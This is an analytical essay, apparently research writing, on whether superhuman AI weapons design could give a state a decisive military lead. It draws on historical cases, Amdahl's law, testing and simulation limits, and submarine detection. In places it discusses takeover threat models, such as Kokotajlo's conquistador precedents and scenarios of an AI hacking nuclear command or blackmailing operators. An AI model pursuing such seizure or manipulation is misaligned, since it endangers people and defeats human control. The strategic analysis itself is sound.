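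Biddle is probably right that the Gulf War does not show what the same lead in weapons would do to an army as skilled as the American one. The best independent support comes from the National Training Center in California's Mojave Desert, where American units with M1A1 tanks and thermal sights had fought hundreds of mock battles against a resident force playing the part of an army with Soviet-designed T-72s. The resident force almost always won despite having worse weapons, though it also knew the ground and fought there constantly.

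### The Spanish conquests

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's comparison with the Aztecs rests on a larger gap in technology, the one between the Spanish and the peoples they conquered in the Americas. Kokotajlo (2020) argues more fully from these wars in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and the Aztec empire of several million people fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro entered the larger Inca empire with 168 soldiers and captured its emperor. Between 1506 and 1513, Afonso de Albuquerque took strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand European soldiers, against states that sometimes had more cannon than he did.

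Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer a large region with technology that is better, but not enormously better, than its opponents'. He thinks the Spanish and Portuguese needed cunning in strategy and diplomacy, which they had learned from earlier conquests, as well as better weapons. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have taken over Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them and gone home.

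Historians put much more weight on the people who fought beside the Spanish. The tale of Cortés toppling an empire with 500 men is one of the myths that the historian Matthew Restall has exposed, according to an Oxford University Press article (2021), because it leaves out tens of thousands of Mesoamerican warriors, guides and translators. Restall sees the war largely as a revolt by other indigenous peoples against the Aztecs. He considers Cortés "a mediocre captain" who was very lucky, according to HistoryNet's review of his work. The historian Fernando Cervantes says in Mexico News Daily's *Historian's book strives to better understand Mexico's Spanish invaders* that the Europeans could never have defeated the Aztecs on their own.

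Kokotajlo's own figures suggest that Cortés took Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, with numbers as well as steel weapons. In the final assault he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies, so the Spanish made up roughly one percent of his army. The Aztecs had between 80,000 and 300,000 warriors. If those estimates are roughly right, the two sides were of similar size.

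Disease is the other common explanation. Kokotajlo replies that smallpox reached the Aztecs only after Cortés was well into his campaign, that it killed his allies too, and that plague played no part in Afonso's victories. The point about Afonso is weaker, because he was seizing ports and never tried to conquer an empire. Kokotajlo later read several histories of the conquests, and in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* he says his overall opinion hasn't changed.

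Everyone in this argument agrees that Spanish weapons alone were not enough to defeat the Aztecs. They disagree about whether the Spanish gained their allies through skill, which a superhuman strategist might have a great deal of, or through luck and widespread existing hatred of the Aztecs. Either way, a small force with better weapons grew by recruiting allies, and a state with superior AI could try to do the same.

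### The *Virginia* at Hampton Roads

On 8 March 1862, during the American Civil War, the Confederate ship *Virginia* attacked the Union fleet blockading the mouth of the James River in Virginia. It was a captured frigate that the Confederates had rebuilt with iron armour, and the Union ships it faced were wooden. It rammed and sank one of them and set another on fire, killing more than 200 sailors, while most of the shots that hit its armour bounced off.

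For that afternoon, the *Virginia* came close to making a rival's production irrelevant in one stretch of water, because more wooden frigates would only have given it more targets. The Union needed a different kind of ship and already had one. The *Monitor*, an ironclad with a revolving gun turret, arrived that night. The two ships fought for several hours the next morning, and neither could seriously damage the other.

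The Union had ordered the *Monitor* the previous autumn, knowing that the Confederates were building an ironclad. France and Britain had both launched armoured warships before the war began, so the idea was available to anyone with ironworks and a navy. The Confederacy's lead therefore came only from finishing its ship first, and it lasted one day. Two months later, Union troops took the *Virginia*'s home port of Norfolk by land, and her crew blew her up because she sat too deep to escape upriver.

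A weapon that nothing the enemy has in service can defeat may still arrive too late if the enemy has been working from the same science.

### German jets and rockets

Germany in 1944 is a closer match for a state with better designs and smaller factories. Its Messerschmitt 262 jet fighter was roughly 100 miles an hour faster than the best American escort fighters. On 18 March 1945, 37 of these jets attacked more than 1,200 American bombers and about 600 escorts. They shot down 12 bombers and one fighter and lost three of their own. The jets were outnumbered about fifty to one and shot down more than four aircraft for each one they lost, but the Americans lost only one percent of their bombers.

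Germany built only about 1,400 of these jets, and many never reached a combat unit. The United States built some 96,000 aircraft in 1944 alone. The jets also performed worse in service than their design suggested. Germany was short of the nickel and chromium needed for alloys that stay strong at high temperatures, so engineers made hot engine parts such as the combustion chambers from coated ordinary steel, and later made turbine blades from an alloy without nickel. The engines typically lasted between 10 and 25 hours. Allied bombers cut German production of aviation fuel by more than 90% between April and September 1944. The jets could burn cruder fuel than piston aircraft, but the shortage left new pilots with very little training.

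The V-2 rocket had an even better claim to be a wonder weapon, because it came down faster than sound and nobody ever shot one down in flight. In the salvo model, this means the defence stopped nothing and every rocket that worked got through. But each carried only about a tonne of explosive and could not be aimed reliably at anything smaller than a city. Germany fired about 3,000 of them in seven months, carrying about 3,000 tonnes of explosive in total. Britain's Bomber Command dropped about twenty times that weight of bombs in March 1945 alone, using aircraft that could fly again the next day.

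Nobody could intercept Germany's V-2 missile, but it was a poor bargain because each one did little damage and cost about as much as an aircraft. The V-2 killed perhaps 5,000 people, fewer than the number of prisoners who died building it. American investigators estimated after the war that the industrial effort behind Germany's V-weapons could have produced 24,000 fighters, although Germany would probably have lacked the fuel and pilots for them. Long-range rockets became decisive weapons only when they could carry nuclear warheads.

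### The atomic monopoly

The United States had the atomic bomb in August 1945, and no other country had one for four years. Japan surrendered within a week of the bombing of Nagasaki, while it still had millions of soldiers under arms. The bombs may have persuaded its government to surrender, but historians still disagree about how much they added to the other pressures on Japan: American submarines and mines had already cut off its imports, bombers had burned most of its large cities, and the Soviet Union had declared war on it the day before Nagasaki.

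After that, there were hardly any bombs. The United States had about two at the end of 1945, nine in the middle of 1946, 13 a year later and 50 in the middle of 1948. Most published counts for 1949 run from about 170 to somewhat over 200. The early arsenal was less usable than these figures suggest, because a team of about 40 specialists needed two days to assemble one of the early bombs, and in 1948 only about 30 bombers could carry them.

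Its monopoly on atomic bombs got the United States little of what it wanted from Stalin. The Soviet Union kept its hold on eastern Europe, rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy, and supported a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia in February 1948. That June, it closed the roads and railways into West Berlin. The Americans sent bombers to Britain as a warning, though these aircraft could not carry atomic bombs. More than 270,000 flights kept the city supplied, and the bomb played no direct part in them. It may have deterred Stalin from shooting down the transports or invading western Europe, but nobody knows whether he would otherwise have done either.

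In May 1949, an American committee under the Air Force general Hubert Harmon assessed a plan to attack 70 Soviet cities with 133 atomic bombs. It expected the attack to kill about 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. It did not expect the attack to bring about a surrender by itself, or to seriously hamper the Soviet army's advance into western Europe. This supports the member of the online reading group who doubted that losing a few cities would have stopped Stalin. The other side could reply that the United States could have kept building bombs, but victory would then have depended on how quickly it built them, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

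An absolute lead in designing nuclear weapons, the most powerful ever made, did not make production irrelevant while the bombs were scarce. Nuclear weapons eventually made some kinds of production irrelevant, as North Korea's survival shows, but by then more than one country had them.

### How often technology leaps ahead

The research group AI Impacts has tried to measure how often technology jumps, to judge how suddenly AI might improve. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) defines a jump by how many years early it came. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new machine that reaches 800 has delivered 100 years of progress in five, so it arrived 95 years early. The researchers called a jump large if it was worth at least 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to make the break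 obvious.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examines 38 trends and identifies 63 events that each produced ten or more years of progress at once. Ten of these jumps were both large and robust, and three of the ten were weapons. These were the atomic bomb, the intercontinental ballistic missile and the Paris Gun, with which Germany shelled Paris from 75 miles away in 1918. The other seven were an Egyptian pyramid, an enormous steamship, two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, the George Washington Bridge and a superconductor.

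The Paris Gun's shells reached an altitude of about 25 miles when the previous known record was about one mile, a jump that AI Impacts values at 227 years of progress. But the gun failed as a weapon because it fired a small shell, wore out its barrels quickly and could not hit anything smaller than a city. The V-2 had the same mismatch between technical lead and military value, since its 1942 altitude record was 120 years ahead of the trend. Germany's jets did not produce a comparable jump in airspeed. AI Impacts finds only one jump of more than ten years in airspeed records between 1903 and 1976, and a British research aircraft made it in 1956.

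Jumps were much more common in single features of a product, such as the size of a ship, than in measures of its overall worth. Grace counts an average of 4.6 jumps per trend in the 16 trends that track single features, and 0.7 per trend in the other 22. This is a reason for caution about any forecast that relies on one impressive figure for an AI-designed weapon. A missile may be a century ahead in speed but no better at winning a war, because its designers gave up accuracy, payload or low cost to reach that speed.

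The atomic bomb was the exception. Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives had gone from about half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to about twice as powerful. The first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, a jump equal to some 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. Grace attributes this partly to physics, since nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones, and partly to an enormous investment that began soon after people first understood that a bomb was possible. AI Impacts found no clear evidence that the early bombs delivered explosive power more cheaply than ordinary ones, but it calls the data weak.

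These counts can't give the odds that the next weapon will be a leap, because the researchers deliberately picked trends that looked likely to contain one. People also tend to overestimate how many leaps there have been. *A prior for technological discontinuities* lists other suspected cases, but a commenter on it who was involved in the AI Impacts work noted that the group had studied eight of them and found leaps in only three.

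### Leads against competent, industrial opponents

No lead in weapons design in these wars clearly beat a competent opponent whose industry was still working. Japan in 1945 comes closest to an exception, but its industry was collapsing before the first atomic bomb fell. Iraq had little arms industry and a badly trained army, and the Aztecs and Incas had no industry. The Confederacy and Germany were the only sides with a striking new weapon but less industrial capacity than their enemies, and both lost. These few famous wars are not enough to estimate how often a design lead wins, but they put the burden of proof on anyone who expects design alone to win.

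Past wars give good reason to think that industrial rivals seldom fall far behind each other, but almost no evidence about what would happen if one did. Leads against industrial opponents were short. The *Virginia*'s lead lasted one day, and Britain put a jet fighter into service in the same summer as Germany. The atomic monopoly lasted four years, and for most of that time the United States had too few bombs to fight a major war. When one side was decades ahead across many kinds of weapon, as in the 1991 Gulf War, its opponent was also weak in other ways.

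In his reply to Press, Biddle says that gross inferiority in equipment would surely have been disabling in any era, and that an Iraqi army of 2091 would not suffer the fate of the 1991 Iraqi army if it faced Americans armed with 1991 weapons. If Aschenbrenner is right that a century of military progress could fit into a decade, the Gulf War may understate the effect of the resulting lead.

Biddle's simulations can also be read as support for Aschenbrenner's view. The more advanced the attacker's weapons were, the fewer mistakes it took to bring disaster on the defender, and with 1991-level weapons a single mistake was enough. Weapons a few decades more advanced might let an attacker exploit errors that even a well-trained army makes every day, and a superhuman planner might be very good at finding them. AI might also supply some of the skill that Biddle treats as separate from technology,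 including the cunning that Kokotajlo credits to the conquistadors.

On the other hand, the defence that worked in the simulation, digging in and posting lookouts, is centuries old. A metre of earth protects soldiers against a sight that cannot see through it, whoever designed the sight. Better designers also would not have given Germany more nickel. They might have found an alloy that needed less of it, but German engineers did roughly that, and their engines wore out in a day's flying.

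## How much of weapons development can a superhuman designer speed up?

American weapons programmes take more than twelve years, on average, to deliver a first usable version, according to the *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. The average rose in the past year, and GAO expects it to keep rising because several programmes have missed intermediate deadlines without moving their delivery dates. For AI to fit a century of military progress into a decade, as Aschenbrenner expects, that average would have to fall to little more than one year.

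### What fills the twelve years

Weapons go through roughly the same stages whoever designs them. Each stage involves some thinking, which a superintelligence could do very fast, and some waiting for materials, test ranges or people.

| Stage | Thinking | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | Comparing options, estimating costs | Decisions by commanders, ministers and legislators |
| Design | Calculations, drawings, software | Measurements of new materials and of enemy equipment |
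| Prototype | Working out how to make and assemble each part | Castings, forgings, parts that only one supplier makes |
| Testing | Planning trials, explaining failures | Range time, weather, wear, repairs after a crash |
| Production engineering | Designing tools and the factory layout | Machine tools, new suppliers, the first faulty batches |
| Fielding | Writing manuals, working out tactics | Deliveries, bases, months of practice for crews |

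The later stages can last much longer than the early ones. Lockheed Martin won the contract for the F-35 fighter in October 2001, and the first aircraft flew in December 2006. The US Marines did not declare a squadron ready for combat until July 2015. Test pilots finished the last of more than 9,200 development flights in 2018, and the Pentagon approved full-rate production in 2024.

Tests kept revealing faults, and the aircraft spent much of the time after its first flight waiting for engineers to redesign parts and for programmers to finish millions of lines of software. A superhuman engineer might have done much of that work in days, so a programme's schedule is a poor guide to how much of its time is spent thinking.

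The Pentagon also has a rapid route for new weapons, which is supposed to take five years. GAO found that 18 of the 40 programmes that joined it between 2018 and 2025 started with immature technology, which nobody had yet shown would work well enough. In a separate audit, GAO reported that the Army's augmented-reality headset for infantry still has no operational capability after three programmes in eight years. A better inventor might help a great deal with problems like these. But GAO also blames over-detailed requirements, which an AI could not make the Pentagon cut back. Most programmes also reported staffing problems, and an AI could do the work of the missing staff.

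A large part of the modern twelve-year average must come from complexity, caution and bureaucracy, because physics and manufacturing allow much faster development. President Eisenhower approved the U-2 spy plane in November 1954, it first flew the following August, and it was photographing the Soviet Union by July 1956. The U-2 was a simple aircraft with an existing engine, and the CIA needed only a couple of dozen, but the engineers who developed it in less than two years were working with slide rules.

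### Amdahl's law

In 1967 Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, pointed out that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the part of a job that the processors can share. The rest takes as long as before and soon accounts for most of the total. The same arithmetic applies to a weapons programme. Let *T* be its length, *f* the share of that time that goes on thinking, and *s* the number of times faster AI does the thinking. The new length is

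$$T_{\text{new}} = T\left[(1-f) + \frac{f}{s}\right]$$

Suppose 40 percent of a twelve-year programme is thinking, and AI does it 100 times faster. The thinking shrinks from 4.8 years to about two and a half weeks, but the programme still takes about 7.2 years because the rest is waiting. If 90 percent is thinking, the programme takes about 1.3 years.

| Share of the programme that is thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instantaneous |
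|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 7.7 years | 7.2 years | 7.2 years |
| 60% | 5.5 years | 4.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 2.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.2 years |

These shares are illustrative. Nobody seems to have measured the real ones, which must differ enormously between a submarine and a computer virus. Almost all the work of developing a cyberweapon is thinking, which may be why people who expect AI to produce a decisive weapon so often cite cyberattacks.

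The right-hand column shows how demanding Aschenbrenner's forecast is. Even if the thinking took no time, a twelve-year programme could become ten times shorter only if waiting accounted for no more than 1.2 of those years.

Amdahl's law limits how soon one programme can finish, but not how many programmes a state can run at once. With millions of automated engineers, a government could start hundreds of weapons on the same day. In the 40 percent case, the first would arrive after seven years, when a lead in AI of one to three years might have long since disappeared. After that, a new one could arrive every month, so the state could build up a large design lead even though each weapon was slow to develop. However, the programmes would compete for test ranges and factories, and work on a weapon that depends on lessons from an earlier one can't start until those lessons exist.

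### Fewer tests and easier designs

Once AI does the thinking 100 times faster, any further speedup saves little time. In the 40 percent case, it would save less than three weeks, while halving the time spent building, testing and waiting would save 3.6 years. A superhuman designer would therefore save more time by finding weapons that need fewer tests or are easier to make.

Suppose a missile needs 20 test flights, each taking two months to prepare, fly and analyse. Done one after another, they would take 40 months. A designer who makes fewer mistakes might need only five flights, which would take ten months. Alternatively, the state could build 20 missiles, fly them all at once and finish testing in two months. But then no flight could benefit from what another revealed, and one shared flaw could waste all 20. Four rounds of five flights would take eight months and leave three chances to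 correct the design between rounds.

Testing is also how the buyer finds out that the designer was right. If *n* trials all succeed, a tester can be confident to degree *C* that the weapon's reliability is at least *R* once

$$n \geq \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln R}$$

To be 90 percent confident that a missile works at least 95 percent of the time, a tester needs 45 successes without a failure, or 230 for 99 percent reliability. A better designer doesn't reduce these numbers unless the tester has some other reason to trust the design. But the trials can run in parallel, so a state with enough missiles and test ranges could finish them in weeks. The trials are expensive, but they aren't necessarily a serial bottleneck, meaning a step that sets a minimum time however fast the thinking is done.

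Choosing a simpler design can remove the need for a test. The Manhattan Project built two kinds of atomic bomb. The plutonium bomb needed an intricate inward explosion, so its designers tested one in New Mexico before another was used on Nagasaki. The uranium bomb fired one piece of metal into another, and its designers were confident enough in it to skip a test explosion before it was used on Hiroshima.

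The US Navy's Polaris missile is an example of designing for fast development. The government approved it in December 1956, and a submarine carrying sixteen of them went on patrol in November 1960. The Navy saved years by taking an attack submarine that was already under construction, cutting the hull in two and inserting a section for the missiles. But the haste also caused problems. During a pause in nuclear testing, engineers added a safety device to the warhead that they could not check with an explosion. The device was faulty, and by the mid-1960s officials reportedly feared that three quarters of the warheads of one version would not work.

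Some physical work could go faster without any new science. A workshop that runs 40 hours a week could run all 168 if robots staffed it, about four times as many. In the 40 percent case, quadrupling the speed of all the physical work would cut the programme to less than two years. But much of the waiting can't be shortened this way. Metal would take just as long to cool, and a committee might meet no more often.

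Aschenbrenner would answer that his robot factories can also build more robot factories. Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* argues that more robots would have to mine and transport the materials, and that somebody would have to build those robots too. This objection is sound against fast growth in the first few years, when human-run industry would still make nearly all the machines. It is weaker against growth over a decade or two, since people also built the present economy using mines, lorries and earlier machines.

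### Simulation instead of experiment

A state could save even more time by replacing tests with calculations, and nuclear weapons are the strongest evidence that this can work. The United States stopped exploding them in 1992, after more than 1,000 tests. Since then, under a programme called stockpile stewardship, its weapons laboratories have taken ageing warheads apart, simulated explosions on some of the world's fastest computers, and checked the simulations with experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. Every year the laboratories' directors report on whether the weapons would still work, and they have never concluded that the country needs to resume explosive testing.

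Stockpile stewardship has also shortened the wait for some physical results. To learn whether the plutonium in a warhead would deteriorate over decades, scientists mixed in a form of plutonium that decays much faster. This made the metal age about sixteen times as quickly, so they could see 60 years of ageing in less than four. An AI that was very good at designing experiments might find many more shortcuts like this.

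But the simulations depend on data from the old explosions. In 2007, the US government chose between two designs for a replacement warhead that it hoped to introduce without a nuclear test. It picked the one from the Livermore laboratory, largely because Livermore had already tested a very similar design. The designers of the W93, a warhead now in development, are also staying close to previously tested designs. A superhuman designer could probably do more with the same data, but the data would help less the further a new design was from the tested weapons.

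Designers can be badly wrong about weapons that differ from those already tested. In 1954, the Americans expected about 6 megatons from a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo and got 15, because they had assumed that one form of lithium would contribute almost nothing to the explosion. Faster computers would not have corrected this error. A better physicist might have doubted the assumption, but would still have needed to measure how the lithium behaved.

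The National Ignition Facility at Livermore is a more recent case, and involves many of the same experts. Its lasers crush a pellet of hydrogen fuel to try to get more energy out than they put in. Simulations suggested this would happen soon after the facility opened in 2009, but it took until December 2022. By then the researchers had years of results they could use to correct their models. They later reported that a machine-learning model, trained on simulations and past experiments, had given the successful shot a better than 70 percent chance of working before they fired it. So AI can predict a very difficult experiment well once people have done enough similar ones.

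Conventional weapons offer less dramatic examples. In 2010, a ground test of the F-35B, an aircraft designed to last 8,000 flying hours, revealed a crack in a structural part after about 1,500 simulated hours. Boeing used digital design tools to take its T-7 training jet from concept to first flight in three years, but the Air Force later delayed the first operational squadron from 2024 to 2027, partly because the ejection seat did not protect pilots of every size well enough. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, said in 2023 that the benefits of digital engineering had been exaggerated, and put the saving at around 20 percent.

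The Pentagon is probably not getting all it could from the tools it has. GAO found that few programmes fully met its standards for digital twins, which are computer models of particular machines that engineers update with data from the real ones. It also found that few were testing a complete digital prototype in simulated combat conditions. Leading companies design, simulate and test in repeated short cycles, while many weapons programmes still fix their requirements years in advance.

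### What AI has done in engineering so far

*AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), argues from the past decade of AI research that deep learning will solve any problem for which people can measure success, given enough computing power and data. AI has improved very quickly at software and mathematics because a computer can run a program or check a proof in seconds. But to measure how well a new engine works, someone has to build it or have a simulation good enough to trust.

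AlphaEvolve, a system that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, has improved both software and hardware. It proposes computer code, scores the results automatically and improves on the best ones. Google used it to write code that schedules work in its data centres, which recovered 0.7 percent of the company's computing capacity. It also found a small simplification to a circuit, which engineers checked and then included in the design of a future AI chip. Google could use the scheduling code as soon as it was satisfied with it, but the new circuit couldn't be used until the chip was made, and making an advanced chip takes months.

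Software has also designed machinery that works. In 2024, the Dubai company LEAP 71 test-fired a rocket engine whose shape came from its own design program. The company says it went from the specification to the start of manufacturing in less than two weeks, and the engine ran on the first attempt. But the program worked from rules and physics that human engineers had written down, and the engine was much smaller than those that launch satellites.

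Most public examples of software designing military hardware are of individual parts. Divergent Technologies, a Californian company that supplies makers of missiles and drones, uses software to shape structural parts so that they are strong, light and suitable for 3D printing. People still choose the engine, the warhead and the job the weapon has to do. Secret programmes may have automated more of the design.

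AI can control a weapon that humans designed. Software flies the YFQ-42A, a drone intended to fly alongside American fighters, but human engineers designed it, and they had already flown a similar aircraft. It made its first flight in August 2025, sixteen months after the Air Force chose its maker for the programme. That speed is better evidence of what a well-run human programme can do than of what AI can do.

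Progress in software still matters a great deal for weapons. Late software was one of the main causes of delay to the F-35, and a state could gain a real advantage in weeks by sending better targeting code to missiles it already owns. But there is no good evidence yet that AI has made it several times faster to get a new airframe, explosive or engine into service.

### Will science itself speed up?

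Pruet and colleagues quote two opposite predictions that national leaders are hearing. Microsoft's chief executive wants AI to compress the next 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials into 25. This matches the tenfold speed-up Aschenbrenner expects for military technology, but it is a goal, and Microsoft sells AI. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan warn that AI could slow science by helping researchers make good predictions from bad theories, which would lead them to keep those theories longer.

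A model can predict well even if its underlying theory is wrong. Ancient astronomers who put the earth at the centre of the universe could predict the positions of the planets quite well, and they could keep doing so by adding more circles to their model. Having the right theory may matter less to a weapons designer than to an astronomer, since a model that correctly predicts how an alloy will behave in a turbine is useful even if its theory is wrong. But the theory matters a great deal when the designer wants something unlike anything in the data, and the largest design leads would probably come from such designs.

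In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Kapoor and Narayanan also expect, more broadly, that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations have to learn how to use it and people are rightly slow to trust it where mistakes are dangerous. Mistakes with weapons are among the most dangerous, but governments at war have often accepted risks that no civilian regulator would, so the argument applies better to peacetime.

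Pruet and colleagues report that sceptics of rapid acceleration cite falling productivity in science as the number of papers grows, and basic weaknesses in AI models. Those who expect it cite AI that predicts experimental results better than people do, breakthroughs on problems that had resisted human effort, and the growing automation of the whole cycle from hypothesis to experiment. Pruet and colleagues conclude that the case for a substantial speed-up is getting stronger, but that very few measurements exist and nobody has a sound way to extrapolate from them.

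The paper considers a scenario in which AI makes undersea sensing progress ten times faster from 2030. That would bring a century's worth of progress by 2040, before the last of the twelve planned Columbia-class submarines goes on its first deployment. But the scenario speeds up only the science and leaves the submarines on today's schedule. Someone would still have to build the sensor network, test it at sea and install it, so Amdahl's law applies to the network as much as to the submarines.

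Armed forces may also be slow to use what the engineers give them. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well the military absorbs it. In his view, a force that can't absorb AI can't benefit from it, however much is available.

Fearon cites Arrow's theorem to support his point about the thousands of small decisions behind a working drone swarm, which are made by people with conflicting preferences and private knowledge. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule for combining people's preferences can meet a few modest-looking conditions at once, and even a superintelligence can't change that. But the theorem concerns only whether the result is fair and consistent, not how long a decision takes, and a determined defence minister can make an imperfect decision in an afternoon.

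### Limits in principle

Some limits would remain however good the AI became. Edward Geist and Alvin Moon of RAND tried to identify them in *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do* (2025). According to Fearon's chapter in Kreps and colleagues, Geist and Moon discuss limits set by the laws of physics and by computational complexity, meaning how much more computing a problem requires as it gets larger. Fearon and Geist both name missing information as another limit, because a computer can't reason its way to facts that nobody has observed.

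Physics rules out a few things, such as sending a signal faster than light. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists other physical limits, including a minimum energy for erasing a piece of information and a maximum speed of computation. Today's computers are so far from both limits that the limits would barely constrain a weapons designer. The paper also lists practical limits, which matter more. Building things takes time, energy and materials, and large simulations take time even on fast computers.

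A design problem can be too complex for any computer to solve exactly. Suppose a designer wants the best combination of 100 optional components and can find it only by trying every combination. There are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰. A computer checking a billion billion per second would need about 40,000 years. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only ten more components in the same time.

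Engineers rarely need the exact answer, though. *10 quick takes about AGI*, a blogger's list of short arguments, points out that complexity results are mostly about methods guaranteed to solve every case of a problem, and concludes that the results have no practical bearing on what AI can do. The essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* adds that a machine could use more resources than people have, and that a small advantage in intelligence can bring a disproportionately large reward.

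Chemists can calculate many of table salt's properties well, using approximations they have relied on for decades. They need approximations because an exact description of even one sodium atom and one chlorine atom would be too large to store. The two atoms have 28 electrons between them. With just ten possible positions for each electron in each of three directions, describing them exactly would take 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

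Complexity is a weak argument against superhuman weapons design, but a better one against some uses of the weapons. A designer can avoid hard problems by looking for a good weapon among those that are easy to analyse. A commander trying to find every hidden missile has to solve whatever problem the enemy sets, and the enemy can make it harder by adding decoys. Fearon reports Geist's argument that combining data from many sensors for a disarming first strike may be impossible for any computer, even a quantum one.

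A designer can't deduce the frequencies of an enemy's secret radar, or how a new alloy cracks after 5,000 hours, from data that don't contain the answer. Commanders face the same limit. Fearon imagines a general who tosses a coin in private to decide where to attack. An AI can't know the result before the order goes out, because it lacks detailed measurements of the toss. Even with good measurements, prediction is limited if small errors grow. When an error doubles every hour, predicting ten hours further ahead requires measurements about a thousand times as precise.

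### Fearon's objection to unlimited hypotheticals

Fearon calls the debate about superintelligence "AGI Calvinball", after the game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go. For example, someone suggests that an AI could hack a country's nuclear command system. The reply is that the country could disconnect the system from outside networks. The next suggestion is that the AI might brainwash or blackmail the system's operators or the country's leaders. Fearon isn't sure what anyone could do about that, but he doubts that nuclear weapons would be among the country's five worst problems by then.

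Fearon argues that if every power physics allows counts as a threat, the only rational policy would be to destroy all work on advanced AI everywhere, by force if necessary. He also argues that racing for such powers would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with them. Hardly anyone who warns of these weapons accepts both conclusions, so Fearon has a point that people argue loosely about them.

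His objection doesn't show that the capabilities are impossible, however, because some vague predictions come true. In early 1938, someone who predicted that a single bomb would soon destroy a city could not have explained how, and the same objection would have applied. German chemists split the uranium atom that December. Pruet and colleagues note that many of the most important disruptions were surprises, such as the discovery that a quantum computer could break common forms of encryption.

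Such a rule is still useful for deciding what to prepare for. By 1939 physicists could name the reaction a bomb would use, estimate roughly how much uranium it would need, and argue about whether anyone could purify that much in time for the war. Some of today's proposals are specific enough to examine in the same way. Anyone proposing to track submarines has to specify what the sensors would detect, how many the ocean would need, and who would install them while an enemy was trying to prevent it.

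## Could new sensors expose every submarine and mobile missile?

Before nuclear weapons, the bigger, stronger or more skilful side usually won a conflict between great powers. Fearon argues in Kreps and colleagues that nuclear weapons turned such conflicts into auctions. Each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war, or by using a few nuclear weapons, until one side gives way. A state that is losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid, so the outcome depends at least as much on how strongly each side cares as on how well its army fights.

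A design lead in tanks or drones is therefore of little use for conquering a nuclear rival, which will almost always care more about surviving than the attacker cares about conquest. A country could still use the lead to win smaller disputes. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, think a United States that lost the race for advanced AI could still deter an invasion of its own territory but could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

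According to Fearon, a state could cancel a nuclear rival's strength only with a disarming first strike or a near-perfect defence. To carry out a disarming strike, the state must first find the rival's weapons. Silos and air bases can't move, and any major power can photograph them from orbit, but missile submarines hide in the ocean and some missiles travel on trucks.

The difficulty of the search would depend on which country is attacked and when. Russia and China have both submarines and mobile launchers, the United States has no mobile launchers, and Britain has only submarines. In peacetime, Russia and China keep their launchers in garrisons, and most navies have only a fraction of their missile submarines on patrol. Pimpale therefore thinks a surprise attack in peacetime would be the most feasible, because the attacker would have to find only a handful of submarines. In a crisis, the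 launchers would disperse and more submarines would put to sea.

### Listening for submarines

Sea water blocks radar and nearly all light, so navies mostly search for submarines by sound. A layer of the deep ocean traps sound and can carry it for hundreds of miles. During the Cold War, the United States laid underwater microphones across the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, which Soviet submarines had to cross to get within missile range of America. The microphones gave a submarine's rough position, and aircraft and attack submarines then went to find it.

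By the 1980s, longer-range missiles let the Soviet Union keep its missile submarines in defended waters close to home, where sound didn't travel as far because the sea was shallower. The Americans responded by towing microphones behind ships and tapping Soviet undersea cables. Pimpale quotes an admiral who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s as claiming that his staff could count the Soviet missile submarines and knew exactly where they were. If he was right, the US Navy came close to exposing the Soviet missile submarines in the Pacific without AI or new physics.

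Sam Winter-Levy, who studies AI and national security at the Carnegie Endowment, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, are more doubtful. In an interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Winter-Levy agreed that the US Navy tracked Soviet submarines well between the 1960s and the 1980s, but said it never did so well enough for a disarming first strike. He added that the Navy had benefited from the submarines being noisy and having to pass through narrow waters.

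Submarines have since become much quieter. In 2018, a retired American naval intelligence officer said that the United States could not be highly certain of finding China's missile submarines when a crisis began, although most analysts think they are noisier than Russia's. A more sensitive microphone doesn't solve this, because it also picks up more noise from waves, animals and merchant ships. In February 2009, a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently because neither had heard the other. AI may be very good at separating a faint, regular hum from the background, but even Pimpale, who is optimistic about detection, doubts that better listening alone would end the submarines' advantage.

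Active sonar can find even a silent submarine, because it sends out sound and detects the echo. Pimpale gives the range of the best systems as roughly 50 to 100 kilometres. Suppose a rival's submarine could be anywhere in 5 million square kilometres of ocean, about twice the area of the Mediterranean. Covering the whole area would take about 640 ships at a range of 50 kilometres, or 160 at 100 kilometres. A very rich state could build that many. But the rival could locate every ship from its sonar, and could then move its submarines, jam the sonar or sink the ships.

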